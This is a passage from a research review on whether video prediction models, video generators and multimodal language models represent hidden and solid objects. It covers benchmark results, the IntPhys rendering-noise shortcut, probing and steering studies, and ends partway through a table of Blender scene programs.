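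The GRASP result depends partly on the settings. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues reported the context length (the number of frames the model receives before it predicts) that gave the best score. They found that using two frames throughout lowered V-JEPA's score only slightly. But *Time-JEPA* (2026) also used two frames throughout and reported 50.7 per cent for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, which is close to chance.

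### Does this show that nobody has to build it in?

Garrido and colleagues argue that if even one system acquires object knowledge without having any built in, built-in knowledge can't be necessary. Their best evidence is that untrained networks with the same architecture scored close to chance on IntPhys, so any knowledge of objects V-JEPA had must have come from training. The results with different masks, amounts of data and model sizes suggest that this knowledge didn't depend on one particular setup. Earlier models such as ADEPT did well on similar tests, but their designers had given them a way to represent objects.

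V-JEPA still has a prior, because it was designed to predict features, and Garrido and colleagues think this design choice matters most. But this prior would apply equally to smoke or crowds, and it is the general kind that Sutton and LeCun accept. The result doesn't show how infants acquire their knowledge of objects, or whether a model with built-in objects would learn faster. It is evidence against the need for built-in knowledge only to the extent that V-JEPA has object knowledge, and the highest scores, on IntPhys, turned out to be unreliable.

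### A shortcut in IntPhys

In November 2026, another team at Meta found a flaw in the original IntPhys videos (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*). The team included Emmanuel Dupoux, who had helped to create IntPhys and co-authored the V-JEPA study. Every computer-generated clip contains faint random noise, one or two shades of grey out of 255. When the designers joined two clips to make an impossible one, the noise changed at the join, which a program can measure even though people can't see it.

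The team wrote a simple detector to show how much the noise reveals. It finds the frame where the two videos in a pair first differ, and picks the video whose still background changes more at that frame. The detector uses no information about objects or motion, yet it chose correctly in 99.8 per cent of 6,480 pairs.

The team then made a corrected version, IntPhys v1.1. Wherever a pixel in the impossible video was within three shades of grey of the matching pixel in the possible one, they copied the pixel across, so that only the physical event differed. The scores of most models fell sharply. (V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 are later versions of V-JEPA, and AVJ-WM is the team's own model.)

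| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | v1.1, permanence only | v1.1, continuity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, size H | 87.3 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, size g (larger) | 64.3 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, size G | 92.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 73.6 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 81.6 |

Villar-Corrales and colleagues conclude that scores on the original videos largely measure sensitivity to the joins. They didn't test the 2025 V-JEPA model on the corrected videos, so nobody knows how much of its 98 per cent score would remain. On pairs in the private test set where an object broke continuity behind a screen, people were wrong 40 per cent of the time and V-JEPA only 0.2 per cent, which looks suspicious in hindsight. The comparison with untrained networks couldn't reveal the problem, presumably because a network has to predict the rest of the scene well before such a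 faint change affects its score. The findings about data, model size and masks are now in doubt too, because they also came from the original IntPhys.

The corrected scores are still well above chance for permanence and continuity. The InfLevel videos show real objects, so rendering noise can't explain V-JEPA's 72 per cent on permanence there. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2.1 reached 81 per cent on the same test, though one version of V-JEPA 2 scored only 45. So some video predictors without built-in objects have learned to predict possible events better than impossible ones when something goes out of sight, though much less reliably than the 2025 results suggested.

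### Richer scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark of 1,416 videos, created with software used in many video games. The scenes have realistic lighting and clutter, and objects stay hidden for longer. In some videos the camera moves away and back, as when a person turns their head. The benchmark covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

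The videos again come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If bricks are in the way, the ball should hit them and change course. Otherwise, it should carry straight on. The set shows both outcomes with and without bricks, so you can't tell which videos are impossible from the ball's path alone.

Bordes and colleagues report these scores, in per cent:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
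|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not tested | 96.4 | 92.4 |

(Cosmos, from the chip company Nvidia, predicts future video in a compressed form designed for generating pictures.)

Even the scores slightly above 50 per cent may overstate the models' ability. Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result for the main set. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues retested V-JEPA 2 on the main set, its best version scored 53.8 per cent, within the range expected from random guessing. People also had a harder task than the video predictors, because they judged each video alone. The original V-JEPA did somewhat better on smaller groups of videos, scoring 63 to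 68 per cent on permanence, but Bordes and colleagues warn that scores on such small groups are erratic. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) mentions that training on video from young children's point of view also led to limited results on IntPhys 2.

Much of the fall in scores from the original IntPhys to IntPhys 2 may come from the shortcut. If the corrected score for V-JEPA 2 is about 69 per cent, the model lost roughly 12 to 16 points in the richer scenes rather than 30. Limited memory could explain part of the remaining loss, since the videos last about ten seconds and the V-JEPA models process only a few seconds at once. Camera movement isn't the main cause, because the models also did badly when the camera stayed still.

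A low score could also mean that the model has the right information but its prediction error is a poor measure of it. To check this, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's features to sort IntPhys 2 videos into possible and impossible (*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, 2026). It was right about 58 per cent of the time on new scenes, while the same method with VideoMAEv2's features was no better than guessing. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55 to 68 per cent for every video model it tested in a similar way, including generators. So the features contain a little information that a simple classifier can use to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

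Hristov and colleagues also found that prediction error can be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half the videos of each kind, the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This was correct for the gap, but it meant that the error was lower when the ball fell through the solid platform than when it landed on it. On this test, stopping seems to have been harder for the model to predict than falling, and its error didn't track solidity.

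### Language models overtake the video predictors

In early 2025 the V-JEPA models seemed to be ahead of multimodal language models on these tests. By November 2026 the order had reversed on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote scores of 77.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Gemini-4 Argon, while every video predictor they tested scored at chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored about 56 per cent in 2025. The GPT-6 Astra and Gemini-4 Argon scores come from a dashboard for which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs the models itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

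The language models also did the harder version of the task, judging each video on its own instead of comparing pairs. They are still nearly 20 points behind people, and the quoted figures don't separate permanence from the other principles. Meta has published the answers to the main set, so the models' training data may have included some of them. The answers to the held-out set are private, and according to Meta's *Leaderboard*, the only way to score a model on that set is to submit its answers.

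If the scores hold up, they are evidence that a system can learn intuitive physics without predicting features of video. They also weaken the claim that AI in general lacks this knowledge, because the best models now judge most of these scenes correctly. They don't show whether built-in knowledge of objects would help.

### Matching sight with sound

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also created IntPhys-X, in which a model has to combine video with sound. For example, it might be given the sound of a drum and have to choose between a video with two strikes and one with three. Other questions are about timing, size, material and location. On these, the team's audio-visual model JEP-AV averaged 65.5 per cent and Gemini-4 Argon 65.3, while people averaged 94.8. Most of these questions don't test whether a model expects objects to persist, because a model can fail to match a sound to a material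 and still predict that a hidden ball will stay where it is.

One task, 3-Cups, does involve a hidden object. Examples first show which sound goes with which movement of the cups. The model then hears a sequence of sounds and has to work out where the ball ends up. People got 84.4 per cent right, and no model did better than chance. But a model could fail by mixing up the sounds or by losing track of the ball. Argon did learn something about sounds and movements in a similar task, where characters move around a grid and the order of the moves doesn't matter. It scored 60.9 per cent, and 75.7 per cent when the prompt hinted that counting the sounds was enough. Order matters in 3-Cups, so the model has to update the ball's position after every move without seeing it.

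## Does a high surprise score mean the model remembers a hidden object?

A video predictor can get a high surprise score without keeping any record of a hidden object. The score comes from errors averaged over whole videos, and those errors can differ for reasons unrelated to memory. A high score is therefore not enough to support Quanta Magazine's (2025) claim that models such as V-JEPA now have the intuitive notion of object permanence that almost all children have by the age of one.

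Part of the problem is that the score averages over all windows of the video, including those that cannot test memory. In the version of the test with two context frames, the model receives about a quarter of a second of video and has to predict the next 14 frames. If the ball is already behind the screen in those two frames, the model has no evidence that there was a ball. Only windows that start before the ball disappears can test memory. Garrido and colleagues raised a related concern in an appendix. They suspected that if a ball appeared early in a longer context and was then hidden, V-JEPA might struggle to predict its return, and they called for more experiments.

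Other tests of surprise are even easier to pass. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model's error rises when an object jumps to a random place, and treats this as a measure of physical understanding. But a model could pass this test just by comparing each frame with the one before.

Xie and Alanwar started with films of magic tricks. Across three collections of clips, V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion on screen and did not pick out the moments that viewers had rated as surprising. Either the model had no expectation about the hidden coin, or its error was a poor way to detect one. To find out which, they designed a test to measure directly what the model predicts for the hidden region.

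### The belief probe

They call the test a belief probe, though "belief" here means only what the prediction contains. It works like this:

1. A program draws a ball moving along a row at constant speed, with up to four other shapes moving elsewhere. It makes two versions of each scene. From a certain frame on, the ball continues in one version and is gone in the other, and nothing else differs.
2. The encoder receives the scene with the strip along the ball's path removed from that frame on. Before that, the ball is visible for about half a second.
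3. The predictor infers the features of the missing patches.
4. The encoder separately processes both complete versions, which gives the features that the strip would have with the ball and without it.
5. For every 0.27 seconds (two frames), the researchers check which version the prediction is closer to, using only the patches where the ball should be.

Xie and Alanwar repeat this for 60 scenes and report the share in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. To measure how much closer, they use a signed distance,

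e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖,

where ẑ is the prediction, z_present and z_absent are the features of the two versions, and ‖ ‖ is the average absolute difference. A prediction identical to the version with the ball scores 1, one identical to the empty version scores −1, and one halfway between scores 0. Suppose the prediction is 0.51 from the empty version and 0.49 from the other, and the two versions are 0.40 apart. Then e is 0.05, and the scene counts as "present" by a narrow margin.

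A model with no memory would probably fill the gap with background, which counts as "absent", so its share would be near zero rather than one half. Xie and Alanwar measure this floor by removing the same strip from scenes that never had a ball. In another control, the ball leaves the picture just as the strip disappears, so the earlier frames show a ball but give no reason to predict one in the gap. They also calculate the score a model would get by copying the features of the last visible frame.

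### What V-JEPA 2 keeps

Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2, called L, H and g, of which g is the largest. These are the shares for size H, by time since the ball was last visible:

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
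| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| No ball ever drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Copy of the last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The moving ball was gone from size H's prediction after one step. Sizes L and g did little better, with shares of 0.00 and 0.17 at 0.27 seconds. From half a second on, size H kept a stationary ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, and the other two sizes kept it in about 15 per cent. Copying the last view would have kept it in 97 or 98 per cent.

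In a harder test, an opaque box closes over the ball in full view. The box then either moves along or stays put, and opens within three seconds. When the box opened, size H's prediction contained the ball in at most 5 per cent of scenes if the box had moved and 17 per cent if it hadn't.

The model doesn't use later evidence much either. A person who saw the ball again in the last four frames would conclude that it had been there all along. But size H's prediction changed only in the step next to those frames, where the share rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

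These shares make the loss look more complete than it is. For the moving ball, a small drop in e between the first and second steps, from 0.014 to −0.030, took the share from 0.92 to 0.00. When no ball was ever drawn, e was lower still at the second step, at −0.094, so the prediction for the moving ball still contained a trace of it, though not enough to bring the prediction closer to the right version. By another measure, which ignores errors unrelated to the ball, the trace was roughly 40 to 60 per cent as strong as in a copy of the last view, and it faded slowly.

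The same approach gave mixed results for other models. VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, kept almost no information about the hidden ball. Cosmos predicts a video piece by piece, so Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities it gave to a ball and to an empty space when the box opened. Cosmos favoured the ball more than it did for boxes that had never held one, whether the box stayed still or moved. When the comparison was instead with scenes where the ball had left the picture, Cosmos still favoured the ball more for the stationary box, in 87 to 97 per cent of 30 scenes, but not for the moving one. The second comparison showed that, for the moving box, the predictions reflected that a ball had appeared earlier, not that it was in the box.

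All of these curves come from very simple drawn scenes with one row, one speed and rigid boxes. Xie and Alanwar didn't test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot's actions. They also didn't test any model with a built-in memory, which would have shown how high a good score can be. They haven't run the two-version test on real footage of things going out of sight, though suitable videos exist. *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild* (Van Hoorick, 2023) describes a collection of real and synthetic videos on which two video models could sometimes follow a hidden target but fell well short of object permanence.

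### The encoder has information that the predictor doesn't use

V-JEPA 2 loses track of the ball even though its encoder detects it. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features to tell whether a visible ball was present, and its accuracy was 1.00, even for a ball eight pixels across. The closed box is a better test of hidden objects. Using only the box's features, a classifier could tell whether the ball was inside with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 for the next three and a half seconds. But the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so its features for the closed box can draw directly on the frames in which the ball went in. This isn't quite memory, and no information would carry over to a new clip.

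The predictor had access to the same frames, but a classifier trained on the encoder's features detected the ball in the predictor's output in only 2 per cent of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. A second classifier, trained on the predictor's output itself, separated these scenes from the controls almost perfectly. So the output contains information about the ball, but not as the features that a ball in that place would have.

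The encoder also failed in tests with real hands. Xie and Alanwar pasted a coin onto people's open palms in videos. After the hands closed, a classifier using the encoder's features could detect the coin with an accuracy of only 0.56 to 0.59, barely better than guessing.

### Why might the predictor ignore the past?

One possible reason is that the blocks V-JEPA fills in during training are hidden for the whole clip, so it can often rely on their visible neighbours instead of the past. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, explain that this makes the task harder. If a block were visible at first and hidden later, the model could often copy what had been there a moment before. But that is also when it helps to remember what was behind a screen.

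To test this explanation, Xie and Alanwar made the task more like training. They hid a block of the picture ahead of the ball in every frame, and the ball rolled into it after two seconds in view. With the rest visible, size H's share was 0.52 one step after the ball went in and at most 0.30 after that. They then also hid 90 per cent of the rest, about as much as in training, which left few neighbours to copy from. The share now stayed at 0.87 or above for 1.1 seconds. Sizes L and g still lost the ball at once.

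This exception matters for surprise scores, because they require the model to predict whole frames with no visible neighbours at the same instant. Size H was also the only one of the three to do well on IntPhys in Xie and Alanwar's tests, scoring 84.2 per cent against 61.4 for L and 54.2 for g. Some of its score could therefore come from a real but short memory. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from only three models, and size H leads size g by only about five points on the corrected IntPhys videos.

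The masks can't be the whole explanation. When Xie and Alanwar continued training the size L model on ordinary video with blocks hidden for the whole clip, it learned to keep a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Something else in the original training must have mattered, such as clip length or the share of the picture hidden, but they didn't find out what.

Uncertainty about the ball's position probably doesn't explain why the ball disappears from the model's predictions. It could in principle, because V-JEPA's training penalises the absolute size of its errors, and Bardes and colleagues show that for a single number, the best prediction under this penalty is the median of the possible values. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of four places, each place is probably empty, so the best prediction is background in all four. But the largest balls in the test were 64 pixels across and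 moved no more than about 13 pixels in the first half-second, so there was little doubt about where most of the ball would be. They still disappeared from the size H model's predictions as quickly as the small ones did.

Giving the predictor better access to the past helps only a little, at least on IntPhys 2. *HERA* (2026) adds a component to V-JEPA 2 that stores earlier evidence and feeds it to the predictor, whose parameters don't change. Accuracy rose from 52.6 to 54.4 per cent.

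### Training the expectation, and what IntPhys measures

Xie and Alanwar then trained size H's predictor for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. For a moving box, the share had been at most 0.05 and rose to 1.00 at every delay, while the controls stayed at zero. The same program drew the training and test scenes, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, but the share was still 0.85 to 0.97 with natural video in the background.

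Even when the last frames showed that the strip was empty, the trained predictor still put a moving ball in the gap in most scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. Another predictor, trained on natural video with some blocks hidden only partway through, changed its prediction when the frames showed an empty strip. But when it kept a moving ball, it mostly put the ball where it had last been visible, as if the ball had stopped.

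The box training also raised size H's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, which could mean that IntPhys rewards object permanence. To check, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions on similar scenes without masking the inside of the box. Objects moved normally in the first version's scenes, stayed still in the second's, and jumped to random places in every frame in the third's, so that no object persisted between frames. They scored IntPhys both with two context frames and with the context length that gave the lowest error at each starting point.

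| Training | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest error | Share for a moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0.03 |
| Objects move | 94.3 | 93.3 | 0.88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 0.18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 0.58 |

None of the three versions learned to keep track of a ball in a closed box, where their shares were at most 0.30. The first two still did as well on IntPhys as the version that had learned to do this. Even training on objects that jumped around at random raised the IntPhys score. With two context frames, the version that had never seen motion nearly matched the best one, though it soon lost track of a moving ball. When the scoring rule changed, the version trained on jumping objects went from clearly last to level with the version that had never seen motion.

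Training can also improve a model's predictions about a hidden object while lowering its IntPhys accuracy. Xie and Alanwar trained another version of size H, including its encoder, on the videos of hands and coins. In eight new clips, it correctly predicted a coin when the hand had closed on one and no coin when there had been none. In the three clips where someone had taken the coin away first, it predicted no coin. But its IntPhys accuracy fell to around 30 per cent, well below chance.

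So a higher IntPhys score isn't by itself evidence that a model has learned to keep track of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar limit this conclusion to their own models, partly because they couldn't reproduce the scores that Garrido and colleagues published. They also used the original IntPhys videos, a month before Villar-Corrales and colleagues reported the faint noise at the joins, so some of these rises and falls may come from changes in how strongly each version reacts to that noise.

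### Scoring surprise only where the violation appears

A simpler remedy is to keep the surprise score but ignore most of the video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Yanbin Xu and Ming Bo Cai mark the first frame where the possible and impossible videos visibly differ. From that frame onward, they compare the model's errors only in the patches where the object differs. If a ball vanishes on the left, a larger error in the background on the right no longer counts.

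They compared this local score with the usual global one on 150 pairs of videos from the set Piloto and colleagues made to test PLATO. They used a small V-JEPA that they had trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children.

| | Local score right | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Global score right** | 47 | 19 |
| **Global score wrong** | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent. But this was early in training, when the model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either score. Agreement was about 89 per cent before training, fell to 59 per cent soon after this stage and was back at about 89 per cent by the end. So the 28.7 per cent figure shows that the scores can disagree, but it doesn't measure how often they do in a model that performs well.

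A better example is a V-JEPA that other researchers trained on a different set of children's recordings. On continuity, it scored about 80 per cent globally but only 54 per cent locally, so most of its apparent success came from parts of the video where nothing impossible was happening. The original large V-JEPA scored slightly higher locally (73 per cent) than globally (68 per cent).

Local scores have problems too. In one IntPhys example, three of four models had larger errors for the *possible* video in the patches that mattered. Xu and Cai suspect this was because an object was moving there, and moving objects are harder to predict than empty background. Local scoring also starts only once the violation is visible, whereas the belief probe tests the prediction while the object is still hidden.

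The dispute over infants' looking times is similar. Bogartz and his colleagues argued that infants looked longer at the impossible screen because it was familiar, and total looking time can't rule that out. Xu and Cai mention an eye-tracking study in which where infants looked revealed a reaction that their total looking time had hidden. Infants' other behaviour, such as banging a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall, supports the original interpretation, but for V-JEPA 2 the more direct test mostly counts against it. Still, the faint trace of the ball resembles Munakata's idea that infants' knowledge of a hidden object comes in degrees. On that view, a simple yes or no would be misleading for infants or the model.

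### Reading and steering physics features

Researchers have also looked for physical knowledge inside the encoder. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through. When they stopped those middle layers from combining information across neighbouring moments, accuracy fell from 78 to 52 per cent in one test, while recognition of objects in still images hardly changed. The classifiers therefore depended on processing that links one moment to the next.

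But a classifier's success depends on its own design as well as on the model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of classifier on IntPhys 2. They counted a set of four videos as correct only if both possible videos ranked above both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by guessing. With VideoMAE's features, the simplest classifier got 31 per cent of sets right, and one that could compare different moments got 74 per cent, the best result for any model they tested. Yet in Xie and Alanwar's test, smaller VideoMAE models kept almost no information about a hidden ball. Punzo and colleagues stress that their method shows what information someone can extract from a model, not what the model uses.

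In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to show that VideoMAE uses the physical information that can be extracted from its features. Alam trained a classifier on layer 5 of the model to detect impossible videos, then added a multiple of the feature-space direction the classifier relied on to the model's features. Adding enough of it made the classifier label every test video impossible, and subtracting it made the classifier label them all possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered directly.

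The result doesn't support that. The classifier computes w·f + b from the features f, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and labels the video impossible if the result is above zero. Alam adds α times w/‖w‖, which changes the result to

w·f + b + α‖w‖.

A large enough α will make this positive for any video, whatever the model has learned. Alam also found that changing layers after layer 5 had no effect, and took this as a sign that physics is represented at layer 5 or earlier. But the classifier takes its input from layer 5, so changes to later layers couldn't have affected it. The classifier was about as accurate on the first layer as on layer 5 (69.8 and 70.1 per cent), which suggests it may have relied on simple visual differences.

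To show that the direction affects what VideoMAE predicts, someone would have to change the features along it, let the model fill in the hidden patches as pixels, and see whether the ball appears or disappears. Alam proposes a step like this as future work.

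## Do video generators respect hidden and solid objects?

Video generators make obvious mistakes about objects. Zhang and colleagues describe several by systems current in September 2026. When Gemini Omni Flash was asked to continue a clip of three coloured balls rolling into parallel tunnels, four balls came out. In a scene generated by Seedance 2.5, a screen slid across an empty area, and three objects appeared there once it had passed. In another Seedance 2.5 scene, a ball passed through a hole half as wide as the ball.

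Objects can also appear or change in plain view. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) gave the generator Runway Gen 3 the start of a video of someone lowering a burning match into a glass of water. The generator added a candle, which the match then lit. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generators on five common kinds of physical violation, including objects passing through each other.

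So video generators don't reliably respect object permanence and solidity. They may never have learned these principles, or they may have learned something about them that doesn't always show up in the finished video.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether a video generator can learn physical laws from video alone. They trained standard video generators on videos of simple shapes moving in a two-dimensional simulator, under laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. With the simulator, they could produce as much training video as they wanted and knew the correct continuation of every test clip.

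The generators did perfectly on new clips within the range of their training. They improved on new combinations of familiar elements as the team scaled up the training, but they failed on clips outside the training range.

Suppose that every ball in training moves at between 1 and 4 units a second, and a test clip opens with a ball moving at 6. A model that has learned inertia will keep the ball at 6, while one that copies its nearest training example will slow it to about 4. Kang and colleagues found that their generators copied the nearest example, with colour counting most towards the match, then size, then speed, and shape least. A generator trained only on red balls and blue squares might therefore turn a blue ball into a blue square, which could be one reason objects change in generated videos.

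Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone won't teach video generators fundamental physical laws. But Motamed and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that a generator can learn particular laws from enough data. Both readings fit the results, because a generator trained on almost everything will rarely have to go beyond its training data. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly says that commercial generators pick up regularities that usually accompany physics, such as things falling, but that nothing in them enforces physical laws. The main lesson for later tests is that success on familiar scenes is weak evidence that a generator has learned the rule behind them.

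### Comparing generated videos with real ones

Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ from real events. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, from three angles. They filmed each one twice, which gave 396 videos of eight seconds. A generator receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of them, and has to produce the next five. A program then compares its video with the real one for where things move, when they move, how much they move and what the pixels look like. For location, the measure is

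overlap = area with movement in both videos ÷ area with movement in either video.

Because two takes of the same real event overlap by only 0.678 on average, the final score is scaled so that a second real take gets 100. The best of eight generator set-ups in January 2025, a version of VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown a real video and one generated by Sora, it correctly picked the generated one only 55.6 per cent of the time.

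Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. Eight data points are too few to establish that, since a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Sora also lost points because it often cut to another shot, which the program counts as movement in the wrong place.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found further problems. Of the 198 test items, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 had reference videos containing movement that wasn't part of the effect under test. Some prompts also left generators free to invent things. Asked to continue a video of a rubber duck sitting on a table, Wan 2.2 added a hand that played with the duck. The team removed the irrelevant movement and rewrote the prompts to specify a fixed camera and nothing beyond the described events. They also changed the scoring so that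 every item counted equally. These are the corrected scores out of 100:

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

All six generators still score far below 100, but the scores partly measure how well a generator follows instructions. Sora 2 gained 11 points from better prompts, largely because its camera moved less. With the original prompts, its score fell from 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 to 15.7 in April 2026.

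Generators can do much better when they receive the full three seconds of video. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) report in *GEOPHYS* that MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters, scored 50.0 with this input under the original scoring. They then generated 16 continuations of each clip with MAGI-1 and chose one using a simple program that measures how smoothly the features of successive frames change, using networks trained only on still images. This raised the score to 64.5, and always choosing the highest-scoring continuation would have given 72.9. MAGI-1 can therefore often produce a better continuation than its typical one, although some of the 16 would be better by luck.

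Physics-IQ includes scenes about object permanence and continuity, but its overall score combines them with scenes about liquids, magnets and reflections. A low score is therefore evidence of poor physical prediction in general, but it doesn't show that a generator fails to represent hidden objects.

### Which video does a generator find more likely?

A video generator might be able to distinguish possible events from impossible ones even if it sometimes produces impossible ones. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested this with diffusion models, the most common kind of video generator. The network in a diffusion model is trained to estimate the random noise added to real videos. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Its error in estimating the noise added to a video is also a rough measure of how unlikely that video is according to the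 model.

Yuan and colleagues made matched pairs of simulated videos, one possible and one impossible, added the same noise to both, and compared the model's errors. The model is wrong about a pair if its error on the possible video is at least as large as its error on the impossible one, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The pairs cover twelve scenarios, including colliding balls, falling drops, waving cloth and moving shadows. The impossible versions include balls that teleport or bounce too high.

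Across twelve models, the average error rate ranged from 43.6 per cent for Hunyuan T2V to 60.8 per cent for AnimateDiff. Larger models tended to do better. For example, the version of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters was wrong in 48.0 per cent of pairs, and the version with 14 billion was wrong in 43.8 per cent.

The averages are close to chance, but many of the individual results are not. In a scene where something hits a pyramid of objects, LTX was wrong 18.9 per cent of the time and Mochi 84.4 per cent. Mochi reliably favoured the impossible videos, so something other than physics must have affected its errors. The impossible motion may have been easier to denoise. V-JEPA's surprise score has the same weakness.

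Internò and colleagues' results also suggest that doing well on LikePhys doesn't require much knowledge of physics. Their smoothness measure, applied to any one of four networks trained on still images, identified the impossible video in 78 to 81 per cent of pairs. Internò and colleagues don't claim that these networks represent physics, and they chose the measure and the network layer using other LikePhys videos. LikePhys therefore provides stronger evidence that a generator's noise estimates are a poor guide to physical possibility than that the generator lacks knowledge of objects. None of its twelve scenarios is mainly about a hidden object.

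### More inside than the output shows?

*The Invisible Hand of Physics*, by Parsa Esmati, Somjit Nath and colleagues, looks for the missing knowledge inside the generators. The team studied three diffusion models on the IntPhys and InfLevel videos. A generator doesn't normally take a finished video as input, so they ran its sampling process backwards:

1. A separate network compresses the video into the form the generator works on.
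2. The generator moves from this compressed video towards noise in 100 small steps. At each step,

   noisier state = current state − step size × v(current state),

   where v is the direction in which the generator would normally move to make the video clearer.
3. The researchers record the activity in each block of the generator along the way.
4. For each block, they train a simple classifier on 60 per cent of the videos to tell possible from impossible ones, and test it on the rest.

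Halfway between video and noise, the classifiers for the smallest generator, Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 81.3 per cent accuracy. The same method gave 71.4 per cent for one version of V-JEPA 2. A classifier trained directly on the compressed video did no better than chance, so the generator must have made the information easier to extract. The classifiers' accuracy also depended on following the generator's own path closely. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still produced nearly the same video, but accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent.

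This result contrasts sharply with LikePhys, where the same small Wan model had an error rate of 48 per cent. The two tests used different videos, and a trained classifier can also find information that has little effect on the generator's total error. If generators already contain such information, designers might be able to fix the problem by making better use of it, without adding anything.

However, the classifiers were given complete clips, including the moment when the screen moves away. A generator might detect that an object is missing without having predicted that it would be there. The faint change in noise in the original IntPhys videos may also have helped the classifiers on that set, unless compression removed it.

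To find out which blocks affect the output, the team also added noise to one block at a time while the generator was making a video. In Wan, disturbing the early blocks had the most effect in making the result look impossible, whereas the middle blocks were the easiest to read. But the team used the same classifiers to judge the new videos, and disturbing an early block could damage more than a video's physics.

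The researchers also tested the generators on Kang and colleagues' films of a thrown ball, and could recover the ball's starting position and speed almost exactly from the generators' activity. But the ball is visible, and a generator needs that information to reproduce the clip whether or not it has learned a law of motion.

These results are evidence that generators contain some information that distinguishes possible from impossible events. They don't show that a generator predicts that a hidden object will persist, or that it uses that prediction when it makes a video.

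### Training a generator on hidden and solid objects

Zhang and colleagues tried to teach the principles directly. They created WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), 150 programs for the animation software Blender, many of them adapted from infant studies. Each program draws one scene many times, varying the objects, colours and lighting.

| Family | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object moves out of sight | 26 | A ball rolls through a tunnel |
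| Screen covers still objects | 29 | A curtain closes over several objects and opens again |
| Containers | 35 | A turntable carries three cups, one with a ball under it |
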